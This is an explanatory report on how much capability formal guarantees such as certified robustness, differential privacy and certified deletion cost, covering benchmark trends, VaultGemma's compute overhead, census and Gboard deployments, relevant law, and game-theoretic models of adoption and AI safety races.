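The table gives the first and latest record results under a fixed guarantee, in percent. The stability rows list certified accuracy, and the privacy rows list accuracy on test images. "Gap closed" is the share of the original accuracy gap with an ordinary model that has been eliminated, holding the ordinary model's accuracy fixed. The yearly rate is calculated through 2026, even if the latest record is older, so that years without progress count.

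| Benchmark and guarantee | First | Latest best | Ordinary model | Points per year | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, every pixel, 2/255 | 53.9 (2018) | 65.1 (2026) | 91.3 | 1.4 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, every pixel, 8/255 | 21.8 (2018) | 40.4 (2022) | 91.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 36/255, built-in stability | 61.4 (2021) | 73.2 (2026) | 94 | 2.4 | 36% |
| ImageNet, Euclidean, 1, smoothing | 37 (2019) | 67.0 (2022) | 88.6 | 4.3 | 58% |
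| CIFAR-10, epsilon 1, no public data | 60.3 (2021) | 72.3 (2023) | 94 | 2.4 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, epsilon about 8, no public data | 71.7 (early 2022) | 85.3 (2023) | 94 | 3.4 | 61% |
| ImageNet, epsilon 8, no public data | 32.4 (2022) | 39.4 (2023) | 76 | 1.8 | 16% |

The table has no row for deletion because the published results differ too much to compare, and none for private language models because VaultGemma is the only large one trained from scratch.

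The choice of ordinary model affects the last column. The smoothed ImageNet classifier from 2019 was a ResNet-50, which scores about 76 percent without smoothing, so it was 39 points behind its own ordinary version. The 2022 method uses a much stronger public classifier that scores about 89 percent. When each method is compared with its own ordinary version, the gap fell from 39 points to about 22, a 45 percent reduction instead of 58 percent.

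The capability cost itself, the loss of standard accuracy, has also shrunk. For the networks with the best certified accuracy, it fell from 24.5 points in 2021 to 12.1 in 2026 at a radius of 2/255, and from 19.4 to 9.0 in the Euclidean series. At 8/255, it fell only from 42.4 to 36.5.

### Five causes

Better training methods have reduced the cost. De and colleagues' five techniques raised the accuracy of privately trained models on CIFAR-10 by about 29 points without changing the guarantee or the data. Such progress can continue, but the easiest gains came from fixing mismatches, such as a normalisation method that DP-SGD can't use, and those fixes can be made only once. Some apparent progress also came only from tuning. Kaulen and colleagues gained almost 6 points of standard accuracy from CROWN-IBP, an older certified-training method. They found that it needed a gradual shift from the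 ordinary objective to the certified one, which later researchers had dropped.

**Larger models and more compute.** When Hu and colleagues quadrupled LipNeXt to 256 million parameters, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on TinyImageNet, slightly more than on CIFAR-10. At 108/255, it fell on CIFAR-10 but rose by 2.8 points on TinyImageNet, so size seems to help more on harder datasets. These gains can continue as long as someone funds larger models, but each further point or two requires doubling the network.

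**Public or generated data.** Generated images added another 7.1 points to the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-100. For privacy, public pretraining has had the largest effect, but less than two points remain to be recovered on ImageNet. It can still help on other tasks, though less when the guarantee is strict. On retinal photographs, Mokhtari and colleagues found that simple classifiers built on a large public model outperformed ones built on fixed filters by 3.7 points at an epsilon of 1 and 6.5 points at an epsilon of 8.

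Tighter proofs or accounting can lower the cost. A more thorough verifier raised the certified accuracy of one unchanged network from 23.3 to 64.4 percent. Such gains can't continue indefinitely, because a proof can't certify more than is true. Verifiers are already close to that limit on the best certified networks for CIFAR-10, as are privacy accountants for DP-SGD. Verification can still become faster, and Kaulen and colleagues urge researchers to aim for networks that quick methods can verify instead of giving slow methods more time.

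Some methods score higher partly because they offer a weaker guarantee. At an epsilon of 4, Rao and colleagues report 88.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.9 percent for the best method that protects whole records. But even if they can repair their proof, the higher score comes partly from leaving the labels unprotected. Other researchers have done the reverse and protected only the labels. Such a change can be sensible if part of the data is public, but it doesn't reduce the accuracy lost by protecting whole records.

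### Why the gap can shrink while the lag grows

Suppose ordinary models score 60 percent on a benchmark in 2015, 90 percent in 2020 and 95 percent in 2025, and private models reach the same scores five years later. The gap is 30 points in 2020 but only 5 in 2025, although the lag is still five years. The gap shrinks because ordinary models have little room left to improve on that benchmark. Meanwhile, developers move on to harder tasks.

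The best models have also been improving faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The best models improved by about 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 units a year after that. A five-year lag is a difference of about 1.8 units at the earlier pace and about 3.4 at the later pace. The latter is more than three times the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Private models would therefore have to improve twice as fast as before to keep the lag constant.

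They would also need larger budgets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. VaultGemma has had no larger successor, so the gap to the frontier has grown by more than a year since its release in September 2025.

### VaultGemma's lag in computing power

Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 7,800 (6⁵) over five years. If VaultGemma is five years behind ordinary models, and training it took as much computing power as training a 2020 model of the same ability, then privacy multiplied the computing power needed by about 7,800.

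This calculation assumes that the lag is exactly five years, that efficiency improved sixfold every year, and that it improved equally for small and large training runs. Changing the first two assumptions changes the answer greatly. Ho and colleagues derived their rate from three families of Llama models, which gave rates of 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and they are more suspicious of the highest figure. An estimate based on the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones was 9 times a year.

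Older estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that efficiency in image classification doubled every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. The table shows how much privacy would multiply the computing power required at each rate.

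| Yearly efficiency gain | Five-year lag | Six-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (image classifiers) | 13 | 23 |
| 2.7 times (language models to 2023) | 140 | 380 |
| 4 times (lowest Llama family) | 1,000 | 4,100 |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 7,800 | 47,000 |
| 9 times (most efficient models) | 59,000 | 530,000 |

Ho and colleagues' full range is from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year, which would compound over five years to a factor of between 1 and more than 300 million.

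The assumption about scale may matter even more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various innovations. At small scale, they could account for an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold, whereas the earlier analysis had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. At large scale, they could account for a gain of about 3,400-fold, including a factor of about 350 from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer.

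GPT-2 was already a transformer, so that gain came before the period that VaultGemma's lag covers. The other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues counted contributed only a factor of about 10 (3,400 divided by 350). They left out better training data and tokenizers, which they think might contribute another factor of up to 5, and their analysis stops in 2023. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found a similarly wide range. The computing power needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers, but improvements shared by all developers contributed a factor of only 7.5.

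The training settings in *VaultGemma* allow a more direct estimate. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 53 trillion tokens takes about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁰, or 2,650 times fewer. Google did not train such a model, so it is only a guess that the two would perform equally well.

If they would, the sixfold rate is probably too high for models this small. VaultGemma's training run was almost certainly much larger than GPT-2's. If it was 100 times larger, for example, a total factor of 2,650 leaves a factor of only about 27 for efficiency gains since GPT-2, which is much closer to what Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest than to 7,800. The cost of privacy for VaultGemma was therefore probably a factor in the hundreds or thousands, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise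 figure.

### Would a simple forecast have worked?

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 21.8 percent in 2018, 32.0 in 2019, 33.4 in 2020, 35.4 in 2021 and 40.4 in 2022. A straight line fitted to those years rises 4.1 points a year and reaches 57 percent in 2026. The actual figure is still 40.4 percent, or 41.8 with generated images. A curve that assumes the gap to an ordinary model shrinks by the same proportion every year is nearly as far off, at 54 percent.

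A forecast for smoothing on ImageNet would have been wrong in the opposite direction. The record at a radius of 1 stayed at 45 percent from 2019 to 2021, so a forecaster might have expected no further progress, but diffusion models then raised it to 67 percent within a year. In both series, most of the progress came in a few jumps, and a trend fitted between jumps doesn't predict when the next one will come or how large it will be.

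The results are also too few to show a reliable trend. The ImageNet privacy series consists of a few results from 2022 and 2023, plus later attempts that fell short. Records tend to rise even when methods don't improve, because researchers publish their best results. If ten groups tested equally good methods, and luck shifted each score by a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best score would typically beat the average by almost half a point. That is about the size of AD-CERT's entire lead over well-tuned interval training at 8/255.

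Results can also vary greatly between research groups. Melis and colleagues trained a network with CC-Dist, the rival method that also uses a teacher, and could certify 59.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, while De Palma had reported 64.6 percent. Melis's group used a different teacher and acknowledges that more tuning might narrow the difference, but those 4.8 points are about twice all the progress at that radius since 2023.

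Progress may be slow partly because budgets are small. Hu and colleagues trained their largest LipNeXt on 16 graphics cards and said they tested the effect of size on only 400 ImageNet classes because their computing power was limited. Kaulen and colleagues warn that fair comparisons of certified training require so much computing power that smaller groups may be unable to take part. Larger budgets might therefore speed up progress, but it is not obvious how money alone would end the stall at 8/255.

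### Guaranteed safe AI

The guarantees in these series cover narrow properties, such as whether a label stays the same. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose quantitative guarantees about how AI systems behave in the world. Their approach has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which outcomes are acceptable.
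- A **verifier** provides a proof, or a comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to set insulin doses. The world model would give the range of blood-sugar levels that might follow each dose. The specification might require that the chance of a dangerously low level stay below one in 100,000, and the verifier would check that the system's doses meet this limit. The world model should cover every effect that matters for the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything about the patient. Where feasible, it should overestimate risk rather than underestimate it.

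Stability under pixel changes has the same three parts, but its world model is trivial. The attacker may choose any image within the radius, so nobody has to find out how the world works. The falling capability cost of stability is therefore weak evidence about the cost of the broader proposal, which might also take a different form. If the verifier couldn't prove a dose safe, the hospital might have a doctor decide instead, and the system would be less useful because it handled fewer patients. With a vaguer world model, the verifier would fail to prove safety for more patients.

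Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model or measure the physical world precisely enough to extend them to the most serious threats from AI. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works on the safety of learned world models and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a model is safe. Errors in what the model observes, remembers or predicts can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through updates.

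The shuffling error in private training was a small example of this problem. The proofs were correct, but they described a different program from the one researchers ran. Researchers made this mistake with a short training loop they had written themselves, and a hospital or a power grid will be much harder to describe accurately.

Supporters of Dalrymple and colleagues have a stronger case on the verifier, because AI is making formal proofs much easier to write. In 2009, researchers finished proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, after roughly 20 person-years of work. *A benchmark for vericoding*, published by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues in September 2025, tests whether language models can write programs together with proofs that they meet a formal specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent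 in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language, and 27 percent in Lean. On an easier test, in which the Dafny program already existed and needed only a proof, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

Proofs that need less human labour would help most with ordinary software, including the programs that train and certify neural networks. An AI system could, for instance, help prove that a privacy program draws its batches at random. It would help less with certifying a large network's answers, where most of the work is the computer's search through possible cases. It also can't fix a wrong specification, because a proof checker confirms only that the program meets its specification.

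Some researchers hope to make the world model easier to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI agent learn a predictive model of its surroundings together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured how much error such a simplification introduces, and work on agents that improved their behaviour with a safety guarantee. The combined system is still a proposal, so there is no record yet of how much its guarantees would reduce the agent's capability.

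## Who adopts these guarantees, and when is the cost worth paying?

Governments and technology companies have used differential privacy for years, mainly to publish statistics and to train small models on data from millions of people. Certified stability and certified deletion have far fewer users. The main laws in this area create some demand but don't require proofs, so developers usually adopt a guarantee only when it gives them access to data or reassures customers enough to justify the lost capability.

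### The census adopted noise, then gave it up

The US Census Bureau publishes counts for areas as small as a city block, and the law requires it to keep each person's answers confidential. In 2010 it did this mainly by swapping records between areas. It later concluded that modern computing had made swapping ineffective, so it protected the 2020 results with differentially private noise.

In June 2021, the Census Bureau (2021) set epsilon at 19.61 for the tables that states use to draw voting districts. A test version in April had used 12.2, but data users wanted more accurate counts for towns, tribal areas and racial groups. An epsilon of 19.61 caps the likelihood ratio at about 330 million. In principle, an attacker who thought a guess about someone had a one-in-a-million chance of being right could end up more than 99 percent sure of it. The demographer Steven Ruggles, who had complained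 that earlier versions were inaccurate, objected that the final one offered little privacy. "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless," he said, according to News Center Maine.

The redistricting tables were one of six sets of tables. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy researcher Ted, gives their budgets in rho, a measure of privacy loss that adds up across releases. The redistricting tables used 2.63, and all six sets together used about 55, or 21 times as much.

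The noise had little effect on the total population counts of most places. The Census Bureau's *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2022) describes tests in which the bureau applied the 2020 method to 2010 data. The noise changed a county's count by about four people either way, while ordinary census errors, such as missing or double-counting residents, could lower it by as many as 248 or raise it by as many as 230. In a city of 2,500 people, the noise usually removed at most five people or added at most six. Some data users also wanted nearly perfect counts for single blocks, but the bureau refused because that would have made the protection unworkable.

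Even so, in June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The two bureaus must instead use coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for instance by grouping ages into ranges. They may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the ban to concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, so the Census Bureau can't go back to its 2010 method.

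Coarsening loses information too, and it sets no mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn by combining many tables. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, predicts a drastic loss of detail in the 2030 redistricting data and thinks most mapmakers would find the result unusable. The ban has already caused delays. In September, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, protested that the bureau had indefinitely postponed the 2025 estimates from the American Community Survey, its large annual survey. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for now because contracts with the states that supply the records require it.

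### What phones report

The Census Bureau collects exact answers and adds noise before publication. According to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, the company gathers some statistics by having each phone or computer randomise its data before sending it, so users don't have to trust Apple's servers with the true values.

This loses much more accuracy. To report a yes-or-no fact with an epsilon of 1, a phone could send the true answer 73 percent of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. With a million phones, Apple's estimate of the number of true "yes" answers would typically be off by about 960. A trusted server that counted the true answers and then added noise with the same epsilon would typically be off by one or two. The method therefore works for popular emoji or new slang, but misses anything rare. MacStories quotes Apple as explaining that hundreds of people must use a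 term before the company can discover it. Apple now uses a similar method to improve Apple Intelligence features, with data from users who agreed to share device analytics.

Apple's epsilons are harder to interpret. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) describes how outside researchers reverse-engineered the software to find them. Each piece of data had an epsilon of 1 or 2, but a device could use up to 16 a day across four features, and this limit reset daily. By simple addition, the total could reach 480 in a month.

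Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the clearest success for private training. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report that more than 30 of its models had differential privacy guarantees, with epsilons from 0.994 to 13.69 and a delta of 1 in 10 billion. Each guarantee covers everything a user contributes to the model, which is much stronger than covering a single sentence. In live tests, the private models did about as well as earlier non-private ones, or significantly better than the older non-neural systems they replaced. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of privacy on performance, and the loss was too small to matter to Google. Since 2023, the company has required differential privacy for every new Gboard language model that learns from users' data.

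These models are tiny, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, and they only suggest or rank words. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains how Google kept them accurate. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own text, clips the change in the weights and sends back only the clipped change. The server adds these changes together and adds noise. Accuracy was about the same with 500 phones per round and a noise level of 0.54 as with 6,500 phones and a noise level of 7, because the noise per phone is almost identical. But the larger noise hides each person far better. It mainly required more computing power, since 13 times as many phones had to take part in each round. Pretraining on public web pages saved about 1,000 rounds.

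The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD requires choosing phones at random, which Google can't do because phones can train only when they are charging and on an unmetered network. Google instead uses DP-FTRL, an algorithm whose proof depends on how often each phone takes part. Languages with many users can therefore get stronger guarantees, because each phone is needed less often. If a million phones are available and each round needs 6,500, every phone has to take part about once every 153 rounds, or roughly 20 times in 3,000 rounds. In Brazil, Google trained a model with an epsilon of 0.994 by using more than 12,000 phones per round for 2,000 rounds and limiting each phone to two rounds, which takes at least 12 million phones. In Spain, with fewer users, epsilon fell from 8.9 to 5.37 and then to 3.42, and the last improvement came entirely from a better algorithm.

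### Epsilons that measure different things

The table uses Ted's figures, except for the census and Google. "Protected unit" means the data that one epsilon covers.

| Use | Epsilon | Protected unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 census redistricting tables | 19.61 | One person |
| Google keyboard models | 0.994 to 13.69 | Everything one user contributes to a model |
| Apple emoji suggestions | 4 | One user's data for one day |
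| Apple new words | 16 | One user's data for one day |
| Time spent in Windows apps | 1.672 | One user's data for six hours |
| Wikipedia page views since 2023 | 0.72 | One user's data for one day |
| LinkedIn audience statistics | 34.9 | One user's data, for each analyst, each month |

The Windows figure covers only six hours, so it isn't directly comparable to the one for Google's Spanish model in Spain, though it looks much stricter. A month contains about 120 six-hour periods, so the simple bound for a month of Windows data is an epsilon of about 200. Most of the deployments on Ted's list also publish statistics instead of training a model.

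Language models that companies fine-tune with differential privacy for their own use are harder to count. In June 2026, Sinha presented JAX Privacy, Google's open-source library for private training, as a way for businesses to fine-tune Gemma models on confidential data. There are no customer names or epsilon values in the abstract, so it is better evidence that the tool is available than that businesses want it.

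### Aircraft and deleted models

Certified defences against altered inputs "are not widely adopted", according to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023). Aviation is a natural place to look for exceptions because its regulators already demand unusually strong evidence about software. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of 45 small neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks had 300 hidden neurons each and imitated a lookup table about a thousand times their size. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace published a trial of similar methods on a network that predicts when mechanical bearings will wear out. Both were research projects, and they suggest that proofs are most practical when a network is small, has few inputs and does a task that engineers can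 specify exactly.

Most documented cases of deletion involve destroying a model. There seems to be no public example of a large AI provider using certified deletion to fulfill people's deletion requests. A provider that regularly trains new models can leave withdrawn records out of the next one. This adds little expense, but the old model may stay in use for months.

### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain circumstances. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation doesn't specify how this right applies to a trained model. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data, so the right applies to their training data and outputs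 but not to the models themselves. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which represents all the EU's national authorities, took the stricter view that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, which must be assessed case by case.

The board accepts tests against known attacks as evidence that a model is anonymous, and mentions differential privacy as one useful technique. A small epsilon could therefore help a developer make that case, but it isn't required. The board also notes that authorities can order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model, which makes the possible liability much larger than the cost of deleting a few records.

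In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built on children's data. The Everalbum order covered any model that used the data "in whole or in part" and required a sworn statement that the company had deleted them. Retraining without the data would satisfy such an order, but certified unlearning might not, however small its epsilon, because it starts from a model trained on that data.

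The main rule on stability is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in many medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model fail. The article sets no radius and doesn't require a proof, so testing can be enough. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

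The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes proofs most seriously, but its guidance is voluntary. In its March 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, it tells buyers to ask about epsilon, the protected unit, the correctness of the code and the security of the raw data. A company that claims differential privacy needs a proof by definition, since tests alone can't establish an epsilon, but companies don't have to make that claim.

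### When adoption pays

Adopting a guarantee makes financial sense if

L + D + W > R + C.

L is the expected liability avoided, D is the value of data the developer could not otherwise use, and W is the extra amount customers will pay. R is the revenue lost because the model is less capable, including the cost of its extra mistakes, and C is the cost of added computing power. The table gives yearly amounts for three invented cases.

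| | Hospital, private training | Chatbot, private from the start | Chatbot, private fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability avoided (L) | $150,000 | $200 million | $50 million |
| Data unlocked (D) | $600,000 | $300 million | $300 million |
| Willingness to pay (W) | $50,000 | $100 million | $20 million |
| **Total benefit** | **$800,000** | **$600 million** | **$370 million** |
| Lost capability (R) | $360,000 | $3 billion | $50 million |
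| Added compute (C) | $45,000 | $50 billion | $90 million |
| **Total cost** | **$405,000** | **$53 billion** | **$140 million** |

The hospital estimates that the guarantee cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million privacy claim from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, which is worth $150,000. Other hospitals will share their scans only if training is private, and the hospital values those scans at $600,000. Private training makes the model wrong on an extra 3 percent of 40,000 scans, and each of these 1,200 mistakes costs $300 in radiologist time to correct. The guarantee pays for itself only because of the shared scans, since without them the benefit would be $200,000 and the cost would still be $405,000.

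The result also depends on how serious the mistakes are. If just 12 of the 1,200 mistakes were missed diagnoses that cost $50,000 each, the total cost would rise to about $1 million and the hospital should decline. Private training reduces accuracy most on rare conditions, so an average cost per mistake may be much too low.

The chatbot vendor has yearly revenue of $10 billion and spends $500 million on training. VaultGemma performed like ordinary models from about five years earlier, so assuming a loss of only 30 percent of revenue is probably generous. Even if private training multiplied training costs by only 100, the extra computing power would cost about $50 billion, more than any liability the vendor could plausibly avoid. Private fine-tuning on customers' conversations is easily worth the cost, because the vendor keeps its public model and pays extra only for a short final stage.

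This condition includes only the developer's own gains and losses. If a leaked medical record harms a patient who never sues, L doesn't include that harm. A guarantee can therefore be worth having for society even when the developer would lose money on it.

### Rivals and races

The revenue a vendor loses to lower capability depends on whether its competitors also adopt the guarantee. Suppose two equal chatbot vendors each have $10 billion in revenue and would gain $300 million from a guarantee, before any lost revenue. If only one adopts it, that vendor loses 8 percent of its revenue, or $800 million, to its slightly more capable rival, for a net loss of $500 million. If both adopt it, each loses only the 1 percent of revenue, or $100 million, that comes from people who stop using chatbots, for a net gain of $200 million. Neither vendor therefore has a financial reason to adopt the guarantee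 alone, even though both would gain by adopting it together.

A vendor therefore adopts alone only when its loss of revenue falls below 3 percent. If better methods cut the loss from 8 percent to 4, neither vendor adopts, but both do if it falls further to 2 percent. Slow technical progress could thus lead to no adoption for years and then a lot at once.

A mandate or a shared industry standard can get both vendors past the threshold sooner if it also binds the rivals customers might switch to. A rule that covered American vendors but not freely downloadable foreign models would leave much of the problem unsolved. Some companies set their own standards. Google's requirement for its keyboard models prevents any team from gaining an advantage by skipping privacy, and Ted notes that Microsoft seems to use an epsilon of 4, covering six months of a user's data, as a standard for private machine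 learning. A mandate can also forbid a guarantee, as in the Commerce Department's order.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a more dangerous contest, in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

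If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice follows from a short calculation. Say the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore holds back only if

s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity (e) at its maximum of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues found that more enmity makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, and so can letting teams know more about each other's capabilities.

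This model can include the capability cost of safety. If each unit of safety slows a team by k instead of 1, the leader's limit becomes Δ/(k × e), so halving k doubles the safety level. This supports the common hope that guarantees with a lower capability cost will make AI development safer.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows why better safety techniques can fail to reduce the risk of an accident. Competitors may use part of the improvement to go faster, or enter a race they would otherwise have stayed out of. Suppose a trailing developer has a 30 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, but racing carries a 20 percent risk of an accident that would mean a loss of 200. Its expected gain is 30 and its expected loss is 40, so it stays out. With no competitor, the leader works carefully and runs a 5 percent risk. Then a new technique halves the accident risk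 of racing to 10 percent. The trailing developer's expected loss falls to 20, so it enters, and the leader starts racing too. Each now runs a 10 percent risk, and the chance of at least one accident rises from 5 to 19 percent.

Developers may respond to better safety methods by moving faster, as some drivers do when they have better brakes. Whether this outweighs the direct safety benefit depends on how many developers are close to entering the competition and how much they value winning. The risk is much smaller for a private keyboard model than for a system that could give one company or country a decisive advantage. Mandates help because a required level of safety prevents competitors from trading the whole improvement for speed.

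### Do certificates cover attacks that anyone uses?

Critics of certified stability argue that it covers the wrong threat, an objection that Mangal and colleagues set out before answering it. The assumed attacker is too weak, critics say, because real attackers can make more than tiny changes to pixels. He is also too strong, because he can alter every pixel of the input exactly as he likes, which few real attackers can do. In a hospital, for example, an intruder who could alter a stored X-ray that precisely could probably alter the written diagnosis too.

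They reply that stability under small changes is a minimum requirement. A classifier that changes its answer because of differences people can't see must be relying on patterns unrelated to what the picture shows, they argue, and nobody should trust it with harder cases. They also argue that no one can write down exactly which images look alike to a person, whereas distances between pixels are easy to define. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. The methods also carry over to some other changes, such as rotations, where a verifier can limit the angle instead of the pixels.

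The argument about a minimum requirement is good, but it doesn't show that meeting the minimum is worth the tradeoffs. To show that attacks are a real danger, Mangal and colleagues cite eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and patches that make a car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit. All of these change part of the image a lot, so a certificate for small pixel changes wouldn't cover them. Several of them also design networks with built-in stability, the approach the paper recommends.

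Their more practical suggestion is to run the certifier while the system is in use, and either reject any input it can't certify or send it to a person. That makes the loss of capability easier to control. If a hospital's network certified 60 percent of scans, radiologists would review the other 40 percent as they do today, and the hospital would lose some automation instead of making more mistakes. But the certifier must then work in a fraction of a second, which favours networks with built-in stability. Mangal and colleagues note that the best tools for certifying networks after training could take five minutes per image, even on a small network.

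The same objection applies less to privacy and deletion. An attacker who wants training data needs only to query a published model, and a person who withdraws a scan has a legal interest in its removal whether or not anyone attacks the model.

### Expertise and trust

A worthwhile guarantee may still go unused because few organisations have the skills to provide it. Google had a proof of concept for training across phones in 2017 and was adding noise to one keyboard model's updates by 2020, but it announced its first model with a formal guarantee only in 2022. When Xu and colleagues at Google let the software adjust the clipping limit automatically, the German model learned nothing in its first 1,000 rounds. A hospital with two data scientists could easily give up after a failure like that.

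Specialists also make mistakes in the privacy calculations. OhmConnect, an energy company, shared smart-meter data in a project whose technical paper reported an epsilon of 0.843. Ted found that the paper had used the wrong formula and that the correct figure was 4.72, or 6.8 if the sampling didn't meet the formula's assumptions. Google once shared data on people's movements with an epsilon of 0.66, but the guarantee covered only whether someone made a trip between two particular areas in a given week. The paper didn't make this clear, and its authors clarified it after other researchers pointed this out. Google and LinkedIn have also each described an epsilon only as "in the hundreds", without stating the protected unit.

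Buyers who can't tell sound guarantees from empty ones won't pay much for either. Suppose buyers would pay $10 a month for a sound guarantee and nothing for an empty one, and half the guarantees on sale are sound. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $5. If a sound guarantee costs $7 a month to provide, honest vendors lose money and withdraw, which leaves mostly empty guarantees on the market. A lower capability cost would help only if it brought the monthly cost of providing a sound guarantee below $5.

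Some researchers have therefore proposed a public register of epsilons, and Ted's list is an informal substitute for one. A useful register would record the protected unit, delta and the period covered as well as epsilon, and would link to code that outsiders can check. The Census Bureau came close to this standard in 2020, when it published its epsilon and promised to release its code. It could never have disclosed the details of record swapping, because they would have helped attackers undo the swaps. But this openness also let data users see exactly how much noise the bureau was adding, while the errors from swapping had stayed hidden.
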